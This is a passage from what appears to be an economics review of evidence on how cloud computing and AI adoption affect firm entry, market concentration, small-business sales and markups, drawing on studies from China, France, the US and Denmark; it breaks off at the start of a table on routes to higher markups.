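Researchers often analyse such an event using difference-in-differences. Suppose 100 firms a year enter online retail and 100 enter fishing. Computing then gets much cheaper, and the numbers rise to 180 and 150. Fishing hardly uses computing, so researchers use its growth to estimate how much entry into online retail would have grown anyway. The estimated effect is therefore 20% more entry into online retail (180 ÷ 150 = 1.2). The estimate is right only if entry would otherwise have grown equally fast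 in both industries. Researchers can check whether entry grew at the same rate in both before the event, but not whether it would have continued to do so.

Most of these studies concern cloud computing, which became cheap during the 2010s. *Cloudy with a chance of disruption*, an article from the Stanford University research institute SIEPR, reports Nicholas Bloom and Nicolas Pierri's finding that the share of US firms using the cloud rose from 0.3% in 2010 to 7% in 2016. Adoption was highest among firms with fewer than 25 employees and lowest among those with about 100. By contrast, larger and older firms had been the first to adopt personal computers and e-commerce.

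### The 2013 price fall in China

Before 2013, Chinese firms could hardly use American cloud services because the servers were far away and the state blocked many foreign internet addresses. In 2013 the government let foreign providers in if they worked with a Chinese partner, and Microsoft, Amazon and IBM announced services. Tencent and several smaller Chinese companies also entered the market, and a long price war began.

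Lu, Phillips and Yang (2025), in *The Impact of Cloud Computing and AI on Industry Dynamics and Concentration*, use this fall in price to study both cloud computing and AI, since AI also runs on rented computing power. They expected the cloud to help small firms by lowering fixed costs, and AI to help large firms, which have more data and can afford specialists.

Lu and colleagues measured exposure using company registrations. Every Chinese firm must register a description of its business and may legally work only within it. For each of 89 broad industries, they measured exposure to the cloud as the share of firms in 2012 whose description contained a word such as "online", "web" or "software". For AI, they looked for words such as "algorithms", "machine learning", "intelligence" and "automation". Neither share measures whether firms used the technology.

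They then compared industries before and after 2013, using records of every firm that opened or closed between 2007 and 2018. The table shows the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure.

| | Cloud computing | AI |
|---|---|---|
| New firms per year | +13% to +25% | No significant effect |
| Chance that a firm closes | +13% to +16% | −6% to −7% |
| – smallest third of firms | +18% | +1% |
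| – middle third | +14% | −5% |
| – largest third | +12% | −22% |
| Chance that another company takes the firm over | Rises, most for large firms | Falls, most for large firms |
| HHI, by assets | −22% to −35% | +11% to +19% |
| HHI, by sales | −19% to −28% | +10% to +14% |

In industries exposed to the cloud, more firms opened and more closed, and the average firm's sales fell by 14%. The fall in the HHI is large but possible. New small firms would lower the HHI by 19% to 28% if they won 10% to 15% of the market and took sales from each existing firm in proportion to its size. In industries exposed to AI, large firms became much less likely to close, and entry did not change.

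A firm's chance of raising money by selling shares rose by about half with one standard deviation more cloud exposure, and by roughly a fifth to a quarter with the same increase in AI exposure. Only the largest third of firms saw the gain from AI. This fits the models in which access to finance determines which firms can bear the early costs of a technology that needs a lot of data.

### How far the Chinese results hold

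No single firm caused the price to fall, and entry into more exposed and less exposed industries moved together before 2013. But in July 2013 the government published guidance encouraging small and medium-sized firms to use the cloud. It then abolished the minimum capital requirement for starting a company in March 2014 and began a national campaign for entrepreneurship in 2015. Lu and colleagues checked the 2014 and 2015 policies one at a time, and the results held. Those checks don't cover the 2013 guidance, which encouraged cloud use in the same year that the price fell.

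The timing also fits only loosely, because new company registrations rose by a third in 2013 but Amazon and IBM did not announce their services until that December. Cheaper Chinese services may account for some of the rise before then.

A bigger problem is that the two industries most exposed to the cloud are internet services and software, while the least exposed include farming, fishing and mining. Smartphones and mobile payments were also spreading quickly in China, and they would have drawn new firms into internet businesses even if computing had stayed expensive. Software companies may sell cloud services as well as use them. The estimates for the cloud therefore probably include some of the general growth of China's internet sector.

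The AI results are harder to interpret. The industries with high AI exposure and low cloud exposure are mostly in manufacturing, where a firm that registered the word "automation" in 2012 was often describing factory equipment. The rise in concentration may therefore resemble the effects found for robots more than the effects of chatbots.

The finding that AI exposure reduced closures is also less precise than its 218 million yearly observations of firms suggest, because exposure varies only between 89 industries. When Lu and colleagues count closures by industry instead, the estimated effect of AI is still negative but no longer statistically significant.

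The AI results on concentration are also puzzling. An industry's HHI depends only on the number of firms and how unequal they are in size. AI exposure did not reduce entry and made closures rarer, so it should not have cut the number of firms. Lu and colleagues also find no effect on the spread of firm sizes, yet the HHI rose by 10% or more. The way they measure the spread may explain this. Its average, 0.37, is far too low for firm sizes in their original units, so they may have used a logarithmic scale, which compresses differences among the largest firms, and those firms influence the HHI most.

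The concentration data come from a yearly tax survey of about 500,000 firms that ends in 2016, so they cover only the first few years after the price of cloud computing fell. The evidence that cheaper cloud computing brought in new firms is stronger than the evidence on how much concentration fell.

### French firms that rent software

*Scaling up to the cloud* (Caldarola and Fontanelli, 2025) uses records of which firms bought cloud services, information missing from the Chinese data. The records come from French government surveys of firms with at least ten employees in 2015, 2017 and 2019. The share of firms buying cloud services rose from 26% to 40%. Unlike in the United States, users were much larger than non-users, with average sales of €370 million against €64 million in 2019. The French survey leaves out the tiny firms, which were among the most likely to adopt in the United States.

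Caldarola and Fontanelli compared the sales growth of cloud users and non-users over five years. They controlled for each firm's initial sales, age, capital, industry, region, share of IT staff and managers' pay. They left out IT companies, because a firm that sells cloud services may grow for that reason alone.

Cloud users grew faster, and smaller firms gained more. The estimates imply about 15% more sales growth over five years for a firm that started with sales of €1 million, 11% for one with €10 million, 7% for one with €100 million and 2% for one with €1 billion. These figures rest on the assumption that sales in the regressions are in thousands of euros, which fits the average effect much better than single euros.

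Firms that plan to expand may also be more likely to sign up for the cloud, so Caldarola and Fontanelli use lightning as an instrument for cloud use. Lightning damages equipment and interrupts broadband, so internet providers have less reason to build fast networks where it strikes often, and firms there are less likely to use the cloud. They estimate that using the cloud raises sales growth by about 6% on average over five years, though the result is significant only at the 10% level.

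Firms can't control lightning, but how often it strikes is a lasting feature of a place, not a sudden change in access. The measure also counts strikes per inhabitant, so a thinly populated district scores high even if its weather is ordinary. Rural firms may grow more slowly for many reasons besides poor broadband, and controls for region and type of firm remove only part of this difference.

The instrument also provides little evidence on whether small firms gain more than large ones. It helps predict which firms use the cloud, but the estimated difference by size comes mostly from comparing users with non-users. When Caldarola and Fontanelli instrument for that difference as well, they get similar estimates with much larger margins of error. The pattern still holds in several other checks. One measures cloud use at the start of the five years instead of the end, which makes it less likely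 that growth led to cloud use.

Among cloud services, small firms gained more than large ones only from software, meaning office programs, accounting and customer management systems. Online storage was associated with faster growth at firms of all sizes, while rented computing power had no significant link with growth. Small firms' advantage was not due to their being younger, since the gain did not depend significantly on a firm's age. Firms that sold online or analysed large datasets also grew faster, but small ones gained no more than large ones.

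The March 2025 version of Caldarola and Fontanelli's paper covers concentration in a short section based on 58 industries in three years. A 10% rise in the share of firms using the cloud is associated with a fall of about 0.5% in the HHI. At that rate, the whole increase in cloud use between 2015 and 2019 would lower an HHI of 1,000 to about 979. Caldarola and Fontanelli call the link mild and think the cloud alone is unlikely to reverse the trend towards concentration. This comparison doesn't use the lightning instrument, so it is only a correlation. Industries that employed more IT staff were more concentrated.

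### Too much data and too little computing power

Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes (2026), in *Is it AI or data that drives firm market power?*, model firms that use AI to turn raw data into knowledge. They assume that a firm with too little AI suffers from information overload, so more raw data leaves it worse off. In most other models of the data economy, extra data is worth less and less but never does harm.

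For example, an analyst at a small retailer might read 20 sales reports a week and spot which products are about to run out. If the retailer grows and the analyst gets 2,000 reports, the analyst would spend most of the week sorting them and might spot fewer of these products than before. Software that sorted the reports would be of little use to the small retailer but very valuable to the large one, which could then use its data.

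Cheaper computing power should therefore help data-rich firms most. Access to processed data, which has already been sorted, should help firms with little AI to compete, because they need less computing power of their own to use it. This should reduce concentration.

Mihet and colleagues use two events and data from 2000 to 2023 to test the predictions. Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power and storage, opened in 2006 and made computing cheaper. In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. The transformer made it much easier to extract useful information from text and other raw data. According to Firooz and colleagues' summary, the opening of Amazon Web Services favoured large, data-intensive firms with access to AI and raised concentration, while the transformer benefited smaller firms that used less AI and lowered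 concentration.

The claim about concentration has changed between versions. *Is It AI or Data That Drives Market Power?* (Mihet, Gomes and Rishabh, 2025) stated that better AI reinforces concentration. *Is It AI or Data That Drives Firm Growth?* (2025), by the same authors, focused on growth and industry dynamism. The abstract of the published article links processed data to lower concentration, but for computing power it claims only that data-rich firms gain more than others. That is a narrower result, because data-rich firms can grow faster than their rivals without their industry becoming more concentrated.

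Both events came from outside most of the firms they affected, but neither changed access overnight. Judging by Bloom and Pierri's figures, almost no American firms used the cloud four years after Amazon's launch. Any effect before 2010 must have come from a few early users, or from something else that favoured data-rich firms after 2006. The financial crisis, which began soon after the launch, hurt small firms that depended on bank loans, and the rapid growth of online advertising rewarded firms with data on their customers.

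The transformer also reached most businesses slowly, through products that other companies built on it. Few small firms used a language model directly before late 2022, and the pandemic disrupted sales before then. The event is also an imperfect test of the effect of processed data alone. Transformers made data easier to use, but training and running the largest ones takes enormous computing power, which is the advantage data-rich firms have in the model. The 2017 results may reflect both effects.

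### Why the results on cloud computing differ

Lu and colleagues find that cheaper cloud computing lowered concentration, whereas Mihet and colleagues find that it helped firms that already had a lot of data. Both findings can be true because they concern different outcomes. Suppose an industry has a data-rich leader with sales of $40 million and many small firms that sell $60 million between them. Computing gets cheaper, and the leader's sales grow by 20% to $48 million. The existing small firms' sales don't change, but new firms enter and sell $30 million. The leader has grown faster than every existing rival, but its market share has fallen from 40% to about 35%.

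Entry could also help explain why the effect on concentration is so much smaller in France than in China. Lu and colleagues count every new firm. Caldarola and Fontanelli can measure five-year growth only for firms that existed five years earlier, and their industry comparison controls for the number of firms, so it leaves out much of any effect that works through entry. They also exclude IT companies, which dominate the most exposed industries in the Chinese study.

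How firms use the cloud probably matters more than either difference. The same fall in price lowered concentration in China's online industries and raised it in the industries exposed to AI. Mihet and colleagues study the use of computing power to learn from data, which is closer to what Lu and colleagues call AI than to what they call cloud computing. On this reading, the papers conflict mostly because they label technologies differently. Renting finished software mostly helps small firms, while renting raw computing power is most useful to firms with a lot of data to process.

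The French results support the first half of that explanation better than the second. Software helped small firms most, as expected. But if computing power mainly helped data-rich firms, which are usually large, rented computing power should have been more strongly linked to growth at large firms, and it was not. The French data end in 2019, so they may not include the AI projects that need the most computing power.

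The results may also differ because the studies cover different periods. In 2006 Amazon rented computing power and storage to customers who could write their own programs, which gave firms with skilled engineers an early advantage. Ready-made software spread later. In France, the share of cloud users that rented software rose from 67% in 2015 to 83% in 2019. If this shift explains the difference, cloud computing favoured data-rich firms at first and small firms later, but no study has compared the two periods using the same firms and the same measure.

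Differences in skill could also prolong an early advantage, even when every firm pays the same price. Brand, Demirer and colleagues (2025) studied more than a billion virtual machines, the units in which providers rent out computing power, used by nearly 100,000 firms. They found large and lasting differences in how productively firms used the machines. New users became 33% more productive in their first year, and their productivity took four years to level off. At that pace, a Chinese firm that started renting in 2013 would still have been learning in 2016, when the data on concentration end.

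## Surveys, business records and trials of AI in small firms

Most of the evidence on cloud computing dates from before small firms could subscribe to generative AI. Economists have since followed small firms through surveys, payment records and the logs of an online marketplace, and one team has tested an AI adviser in a trial.

### How many firms use AI

AI adoption among US firms in late 2025 was 18% in a Census Bureau survey and 78% in a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey. The Census Bureau surveys a rotating sample of 1.2 million businesses. The Atlanta Fed surveyed about 1,000 executives, whose answers form the US part of the four-country study by Yotzov and colleagues. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) compares the two surveys.

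| US survey, late 2025 | What counts as use | How firms are weighted | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, old question | Producing goods or services, past two weeks | Equally | About 10% |
| Census Bureau, new question | Any business function, past two weeks | Equally | 18% |
| Census Bureau, new question | Any business function, past two weeks | By employment | 32% |
| Executives | Any of seven AI technologies | Equally | 69% |
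| Executives | Any of seven AI technologies | By employment | 78% |
| Executives | Text generation with a language model | By employment | 54% |

The Census Bureau changed its survey question about AI use in November 2025. A firm that used a chatbot only to write job adverts would probably have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. The measured rate of AI use rose from about 10% to about 18%, as Tabarrok notes in *AI and Employment* (2026). It rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. The rise was probably larger in manufacturing because manufacturers use AI more in their offices than on the production line, whereas firms such as consultancies sell their office work.

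Allen thinks the 60-point gap between the two surveys comes mainly from their samples and units of analysis. Of the executives' firms, 38% have fewer than 50 employees, compared with 90% of the firms that answer the Census Bureau, and large firms use AI more. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that the Census Bureau's employment-weighted rate is only 32%, so weighting explains about 14 points of the gap. The mix of firm sizes can't explain the rest either, because a sample with the executives' mix would give a rate of only about 30%, even at the higher Census rates of October 2026.

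Most of the difference must therefore come from differences in the surveys' questions and respondents. The executives chose from a list that included language models, image processing and robots, which may have reminded them of uses they would otherwise have forgotten. Allen adds that Census respondents may think the question refers only to substantial use, and that executives may feel pressure to report some AI use. Firms that agree to answer a central bank's survey every month may also differ from other firms of the same size.

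Much of the AI use that executives report is light. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and about nine in ten said it had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years. The 70% figure is a reasonable estimate of the share of firms that use AI at all, but the Census figure is probably closer to the share that use it enough to affect competition.

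British figures vary as widely. Yotzov and colleagues found that 71% of UK firms used AI around the end of 2025, up from 61% early that year. They also cite an official survey that found 9% in 2023 and an Institute of Directors survey that found 49% in 2025. Some of this is real growth, but adoption cannot have been both 49% and 61% in the same year by the same definition.

Payment records don't depend on how survey questions are worded. JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) uses bank account data to track small firms' payments to AI companies. The share that paid rose from 5.2% in January 2023 to 17.7% at the end of 2025. This measure misses free chatbots and AI built into other software. Chase (2026) found that most small firms that paid for AI by card in July 2026 spent no more than $50 that month.

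Other payment data give a much higher rate. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for AI in September 2026. That figure appears to come from Ramp, a company-card provider whose customers are not a random sample of firms.

### Whether small firms are catching up in adoption

The Census Bureau's data are the most useful for comparing firms of different sizes, because it asks all of them the same question. These are the rates that Willison charts for early October 2026, averaged over six surveys:

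| Employees | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

Firm size makes little difference to AI use below 50 employees and a large difference above that. Calvino, Costa and Haerle (2026), in *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*, also found that larger firms in 15 countries were more likely to use AI and other advanced technologies. Industry differences between large and small firms did not explain the pattern.

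The gap in AI use between large firms and all firms widened during 2026, from about 12 percentage points to 16. At the start of the year, about 30% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with about 18% of all firms, most of which are very small. By early October, the figures were 40.7% and, according to Kent Applied, 24.6%. Both rates rose by a little over a third, so large firms are still about 1.65 times as likely to use AI as firms overall.

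AI use began rising later among small firms. Between December 2025 and May 2026, it rose among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Among firms with up to four employees, it then rose clearly, from under 20% in early May to 23.3% in October. Later figures may be harder to compare, because an executive order led the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its question from 19 October.

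The share of firms that use AI exaggerates the advantage of large firms in one respect, because a firm counts as a user if any of its teams uses AI. Suppose that every team of five people has an independent 10% chance of using AI. Then 10% of five-person firms would use it, compared with 65% of firms with ten such teams (1 − 0.9^10). Allen makes a similar point and notes that AI use may have a smaller effect on a large firm's business.

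AI use also varies with age, separately from size. Yotzov and colleagues found lower use at older UK firms and at those with older directors, although the link with firm age weakened once they controlled for other characteristics. In JPMorganChase's records, 6.5% of businesses founded in 2025 paid for AI in their first month, compared with 1.2% of those founded in 2019, before chatbots were widely available.

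### Sales at small firms that use AI

Barwick and colleagues measured the largest gains, on a Chinese e-commerce platform. The platform's built-in AI tools have made product pictures, videos and descriptions since April 2024. Since July 2024, they have also written daily performance reports, suggested products and suppliers, and helped with customer service. The platform logs every request, so the researchers could see which sellers used the tools, what they used them for, and how their sales changed each month between October 2023 and July 2025.

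The study matched sellers that adopted the tools with similar sellers that did not, and compared how their sales changed. Adoption raised monthly sales by 51.6%, and nearly all of the gain came from a 47.0% increase in the number of orders. The average order was about 3% larger (1.516 ÷ 1.470 = 1.03). Adopters also reached more customers, changed their products faster and offered better service. The smallest sellers had the largest proportional gains.

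Barwick and colleagues attribute the growth to lower costs and better information. The tools made routine work cheaper, and sellers spent less staff time on each order. The gains were largest for sellers whose costs had been highest relative to sales. The tools also gave buyers more information about products and sellers better information about buyers, which helped most where demand was hard to predict, especially for small sellers.

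A 52% gain is surprisingly large for a tool that costs $14 a month. A seller with monthly sales of $5,000 would sell about $2,600 more a month, and it is hard to see why anyone would turn that down. The sellers who signed up may have been those about to put more effort into their shops, and matching on past sales can't fully remove that difference. Barwick and colleagues got similar results with an instrumental variable, which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation.

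The main estimates cover only sellers with annual sales below 5 million yuan, or about $700,000. The smallest of these sellers gained most, but the estimates do not establish that they narrowed the gap with large sellers. The platform also owns the tool, so its sellers depend on a single provider for both their customers and their AI.

The gains are much smaller among American small businesses. The JPMorganChase Institute's *Scaling up* (2026) used bank transactions from about 124,000 of them to compare firms that paid for AI regularly with firms that had tried it but did not use it regularly. Regular users took in about $47,000 more in their first year, about 4% of the average firm's revenue of $1.2 million (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Small businesses using AI made $47,000 more in a year, JPMorganChase finds*).

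The firms' expenses also rose, by about $31,000, and their profit margins hardly changed. Babina and colleagues similarly found that listed firms investing in AI during the 2010s grew without becoming measurably more efficient. The steady margins are also some evidence against a rise in market power at the small firms, though bank records don't include prices or marginal costs.

Firms that had also tried AI are a better comparison group for regular users than firms that never did, because they too were interested in the technology. But a firm may keep its AI subscription because its business is growing, and drop it when sales are poor. Regular users also shifted their card spending towards digital marketing, which could have raised sales without AI. The 4% is therefore better read as an upper estimate of what regular AI use added for a typical firm in this group.

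The American and Chinese estimates differ partly because the businesses differ. A better product description can bring in orders the same day on a shopping platform, but a plumber or a restaurant gains less from one. The Chinese tool was also already connected to each shop's stock and orders, while an American firm that subscribes to a chatbot usually has to set up those connections itself.

### Which small firms gain

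In the American data, the gain depended on the age of the firm. Lichtenberg reports the results for the thirteenth to eighteenth months of regular use:

| Age of business | Revenue relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|
| 3 years or less | +6.1% |
| 4 to 7 years | +7.3% |
| 8 years or more | No statistically significant gain |

Chi Mac, who co-wrote the report, suggested to Lichtenberg that older firms have established processes that make new technology harder to fit in, but said this can't be tested with the data. Older firms may also have less room to grow. A café whose tables are already full gains little from better advertising, even if the technology is easy to fit in.

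This pattern could increase competition, since young firms are most likely to challenge established leaders. But the older firms in this sample are small too. If a four-year-old bakery wins customers from a twenty-year-old one, the supermarket's share stays the same.

The owner's judgement also matters. In a trial by Otis and colleagues, an AI adviser helped strong entrepreneurs and hurt weak ones. Trials are strong evidence of cause because the tool is assigned at random, rather than going to the owners who are keenest to use it.

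Equal access can therefore widen the gap between small firms. Suppose ten strong shops each sell $2,000 a month and ten weak ones each sell $1,000. If the adviser raises the strong shops' sales by 10% and lowers the weak ones' by 10%, total sales rise by about 3% and the strong shops' share rises from 67% to 71%.

The trial and the platform study tested different kinds of tools, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. The platform's tools mostly carried out tasks, such as making pictures and answering customers, so weak sellers got usable results without much skill. The trial's assistant gave advice, and its value depended on how well the owner could tell good suggestions from bad ones. A reasonable guess is that AI narrows differences between firms when it does the work and widens them when someone has to judge its output. No study has yet tested both kinds of tools on the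 same firms.

### Sales without hiring

Employment data seem less encouraging for small firms. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) combined Denmark's official survey of technology use with monthly records of every wage payment in the country. They studied firms that first reported using AI in 2023. These firms were already larger than non-adopters, so the researchers estimated each firm's employment trend in 2021 and 2022 and measured how far its employment later departed from that trend.

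By late 2025, employment at adopters was about 11% below its earlier trend, relative to similar non-adopters. The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, where employment was about 15% below trend, while employment at larger adopters stayed on trend. Adopters hired less but did not lose more of their existing staff. Employment fell about 25% below trend in the occupations most exposed to AI and 7% in others, and wages did not change.

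A firm can fall below its employment trend and still grow. One with 40 staff that was on course for 50 would have 42.5 if it were 15% below trend. It could also keep the sales it was on course for. If each worker would have brought in $200,000, 50 staff would have sold $10 million, and 42.5 could sell the same amount if each brought in about $235,000, or 18% more. The drop in hiring for the jobs that AI does best and the fall in staff time per order on the Chinese platform both fit the explanation that firms are maintaining sales with fewer workers than expected.

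An 18% rise in sales per worker would be large, however, and about half of the Danish adopters said AI had not yet been profitable. Some may have adopted AI because they expected weak demand and wanted to avoid hiring. Bonin and colleagues make no causal claim and think a firm's wider strategy probably drives its decisions about both AI and hiring. They found that the fastest-growing small adopters grew about as fast as the fastest-growing non-adopters. Adopters and non-adopters differed among firms with middling or weak growth, though the estimates for the weakest were imprecise.

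Firms report almost no effect on jobs in surveys. Tabarrok notes that in the Census Bureau's survey for November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% reported no change in employment from AI over the previous six months, with similar answers from firms of all sizes. A manager who decided not to replace someone may not think of that as an effect of AI, so the survey could miss the effect that shows up in the Danish wage records. The Danish firms were also early adopters that had used AI for over two years, while many American firms had only just started.

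The Danish employment figures suggest that large adopters were gaining relative to small ones, but sales may have moved differently, as they did when robots spread through American manufacturing. The effects are so far too small to show up in total Danish employment.

### Sales taken from rivals and growth of the market

A firm that grows after adopting AI may be serving new demand or taking customers from firms without it, and comparing adopters with non-adopters doesn't show which. For example, suppose two online shops each sell $100 a day. One adopts AI and takes $20 of sales from the other, so they now sell $120 and $80. A researcher who used the second shop as a control would conclude that AI raised the adopter's sales by 50% (120 ÷ 80 = 1.5), when they actually rose by 20% and total sales did not change.

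This matters for the platform study because its headline estimate is about that size. Barwick and colleagues therefore also compared whole product categories. In categories where buyers and sellers had found it harder to get information, existing sellers sold more, and more new sellers and new products entered. They conclude that AI expanded markets instead of only moving sales from non-adopters to adopters.

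That is good evidence that the platform's own markets grew, but weaker evidence that total spending grew, because customers may have bought less in physical shops, on other platforms or in other categories. A household that buys a lamp online after seeing a better picture might otherwise have bought one in town. Whether the online sale is additional or replaces one in town matters a lot for a measure of concentration covering all lamp sellers.

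In American legal services, by contrast, there is evidence of work moving between firms but little evidence that AI caused it. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) reports that the largest US law firms' revenue grew by 13% in 2025 although their billable hours were nearly flat. Demand grew faster at lower-priced firms, and firms with lower revenue per lawyer reported using AI more.

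Whether large or cheaper firms gained business depends on whether it is measured in hours or revenue. In a simplified market, the large firms bill 50 hours at $1,000 and the cheaper firms bill 100 hours at $500, so each group has half of the revenue. The next year, the large firms still bill 50 hours, but at $1,130, and the cheaper firms bill 105 hours at $520. The large firms' share of hours falls from 33.3% to 32.3%, but their share of revenue rises to 50.9%. Concentration measured by revenue would therefore rise, even though clients were moving work to the cheaper firms.

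Zhang and colleagues' model explains why the largest firms might raise their prices while losing work. AI improves the cheaper firms, so clients move routine, price-sensitive work to them. The largest firms keep the work for which clients care most about reputation and judgement, and these clients are less likely to leave when prices rise.

For instance, a premium firm might have costs of $300 an hour and charge one rate for all its work. For each $1 it adds to the rate, it loses 1% of its routine work but only 0.2% of its high-stakes work. In the model, if the firm does not use AI itself, its best margin over cost is 1 divided by the average of these percentages, weighted by hours. If half of its hours are routine, the average is 0.6%, so the best margin is 1 ÷ 0.006, or $167, and the rate is $467. If better competition for routine work reduces it to a fifth of the firm's hours, the average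 falls to 0.36%, the best margin rises to $278 and the rate rises to $578. The firm's markup, which is its rate divided by its cost, rises from 1.56 to 1.93.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that much of the shift to cheaper firms predates generative AI. Billable hours in patent and tax law, for example, were already falling. The researchers also found no systematic sign that demand fell faster after 2022 in the specialties where AI performs best. The 13% growth could reflect a strong year for expensive work, so these results are consistent with the model but don't establish that AI is the cause. The researchers work for micro1, a company that publishes some of the legal-AI benchmarks they cite.

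Some clients have stopped using lawyers. People represented themselves in 16.8% of non-prisoner federal civil cases in the 2025 fiscal year, after the share had stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% for nearly two decades. Zhang and colleagues estimated that the share rose by 6.6 percentage points more than it did for prisoners' petitions in the same districts, or 5.7 points more after adjusting for an earlier trend. Household spending on legal services stayed above its pre-pandemic trend, so many of these people may not have hired a lawyer anyway. Self-representation limits what law firms can charge, but measures of their market shares don't include it.

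### New firms

If AI lowers the cost of starting a business, more firms should open. Yotzov and colleagues note that US business formation has run well above its pre-pandemic rate since 2021, and that the number of new businesses expected to hire staff has risen further since early 2025. Generative AI can't have started the surge, which began before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. The timing of the later rise is more consistent with an AI effect, but interest rates, demand and many other things changed too. The figures are also projections, not counts of firms that opened and hired.

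Allen cites a study by Dinlersoz, Dogan and Zolas, which found that the formation of AI-related businesses jumped in 2023 after ChatGPT's launch. The new businesses probably include many that build or sell AI products, which add to competition among AI suppliers. A new accountancy firm that relies on a chatbot would instead add to competition among accountants.

The best evidence that AI helps new firms enter markets where it is used comes from the Chinese platform, where entry rose more in product categories with the greatest information problems. But opening an online shop is cheap, and some of these new sellers may be existing firms that used to sell elsewhere. Entry could respond much less in a business that needs a licence, premises or a large stock.

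In the bank records, new American firms adopt AI much sooner than earlier generations did. Businesses founded in 2025 took about six months to reach 10% adoption, while those founded in 2019 took more than six years. But a firm may open for unrelated reasons and then buy AI. If AI were drawing people into business by making expertise cheaper, business formation should have risen most in fields that rely on specialists. National totals can't be used to check this because they combine all fields.

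### From small firms' growth to market shares

Even if the gains at small firms are real, they need not reduce concentration, because large firms are more likely to use AI. Suppose small firms have 30% of an industry's sales and large firms have 70%. Suppose also that AI users make up 22% of small firms and 41% of large ones, roughly in line with the Census Bureau's figures, and account for the same percentages of each group's sales. If every user grows by 4%, as in the American bank data, the small firms' share falls from 30% to 29.8%. Small users would have to grow almost twice as fast as large ones to keep their group's share constant.

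If small users grew by 4% and other firms did not grow, small firms' share would rise to 30.2%. The gains measured in the United States are therefore too small to change concentration much in either direction at current adoption rates. If small users instead grew by 50%, a gain as large as those on the Chinese platform, and large users grew by 4%, small firms' share would rise to nearly 32%, and it would keep rising as more small firms adopted.

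Which of these cases is closest to reality depends on how much large firms in the same markets gain, and none of the studies measures that alongside small firms' gains. Barwick and colleagues' main estimates leave out the larger sellers, and the JPMorganChase Institute studied only small businesses. The Danish comparison includes large firms but measures their staff rather than the firms' gains. Zhang and colleagues compare groups of law firms but don't calculate the top firms' market share or the HHI. The surveys record how many firms use AI but not how much they gain, and the 15% turning point in Firooz, Leduc and Liu's model depends on both, so the surveys can't show whether adoption has passed it.

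Whether AI tools raise or lower concentration on a platform could also depend on how the market is defined. If the tools help thousands of small sellers grow, concentration among sellers falls. But if their new sales come from shops outside the platform, a larger share of retail trade passes through one company, which owns the tools and sets the sellers' fees.

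## Evidence on markups and on pricing software

A firm's customer base and its markup can each grow without the other growing. Most studies that measure markups directly compare industries that rely heavily on digital technology with those that don't.

### Markups in digital industries

In *Mark-ups in the digital era*, Calligaris, Criscuolo and Marcolin (2024) combined company accounts and patent records from 25 countries with measures of how much technology each industry uses. Between 2001 and 2014 the average markup rose, mainly because of firms in the top half of the distribution. In the 2018 version, markups in the bottom half showed no trend. Markups were higher in digital-intensive industries, and the gap grew. The OECD puts markups in the most digital-intensive industries 55% above those in less digital ones.

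If a typical firm in a less digital industry has a markup of 1.2, a 55% gap implies 1.86 for a firm in a highly digital one. Market power alone probably doesn't explain a gap that large, since firms that rely on software also need high markups to cover their fixed costs.

Calligaris and colleagues checked this explanation and several others. They found that intangible assets mattered more for a firm's markup than any other part of digitalisation, and that an industry's fixed costs, concentration, openness to trade and regulation did not explain this. But their fixed-cost check compares industries, and within an industry the firms with the most software may also have the highest fixed costs.

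The upward trend in markups is less certain than the gap between industries. Jona-Lasinio, Manzocchi and Marvasi (2024) used country and industry totals for 1995 to 2020 in *Intangible capital, markups, and productivity growth* and found that markups fell slightly in the European Union and rose in the United States. Comparing industries within a country is safer because any error that affects them all equally cancels out.

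The OECD's *Scale, market power and competition in a digital world* (2021) reports that larger firms have higher markups and that this link has strengthened over time, most of all in digital-intensive sectors. Mertens and Mottironi's contrary finding leaves it unclear whether the largest firms have the highest markups.

### Using AI and inventing it

Digital-intensive industries include both firms that sell technology and firms that use it. *Competition in the age of AI* (2026), by Calligaris and other economists working with the OECD, separates these two groups, and also separates generative from non-generative AI. Firms that adopted non-generative AI did not have significantly larger increases in market power. Firms that patented AI inventions had faster markup growth, particularly in information and communication technology (ICT), where firms sell AI.

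For a retailer or manufacturer that uses AI, the relevant result is the one on adoption, which agrees with Babina and colleagues, who found no change in markups at listed US firms that invested in AI before 2018. Neither result proves the effect is zero. If adoption raised markups by 2%, with a margin of error of 3 points either way, researchers would report no significant effect. Yet a firm whose markup rose from 1.20 to 1.224 with no change in costs would keep roughly an extra 2% of its sales as profit.

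The patent result has more than one explanation. A patent temporarily stops rivals from copying an invention, which lets its owner charge more. But firms that were already doing well may have more money for research, and a correlation can't distinguish between these explanations. *Competition in the age of AI* also links concentration in AI innovation to concentration in sales, and that link is hard to interpret for the same reason.

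The paper's evidence on generative AI is descriptive. It compares firms by their exposure, meaning how much the technology could affect their work, not by whether they use it. Smaller firms appear to have opportunities, while firms with stronger existing capabilities have advantages. Barwick and colleagues' model contains the same tension.

AI start-ups attract a lot of venture capital, but large incumbents often buy them. A purchase can remove a future competitor. It can also deprive other users of a tool, for example if a large retailer buys the maker of an inventory-forecasting program and stops selling it to other shops. But the prospect of a sale also persuades some founders to start companies and some investors to fund them. Counting acquisitions doesn't show which effect is larger.

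### Three routes to a higher markup

Whether customers lose from a higher markup depends on what caused it. A firm may cut its costs and pass on only part of the saving. It may improve its product, or make it more distinct from rivals' products, so that customers will pay more. Or its rivals may compete less on price. The figures below are for a firm that starts with a price of $12 and a marginal cost of $10.

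| | Price | Marginal cost | Markup | Effect on customers |
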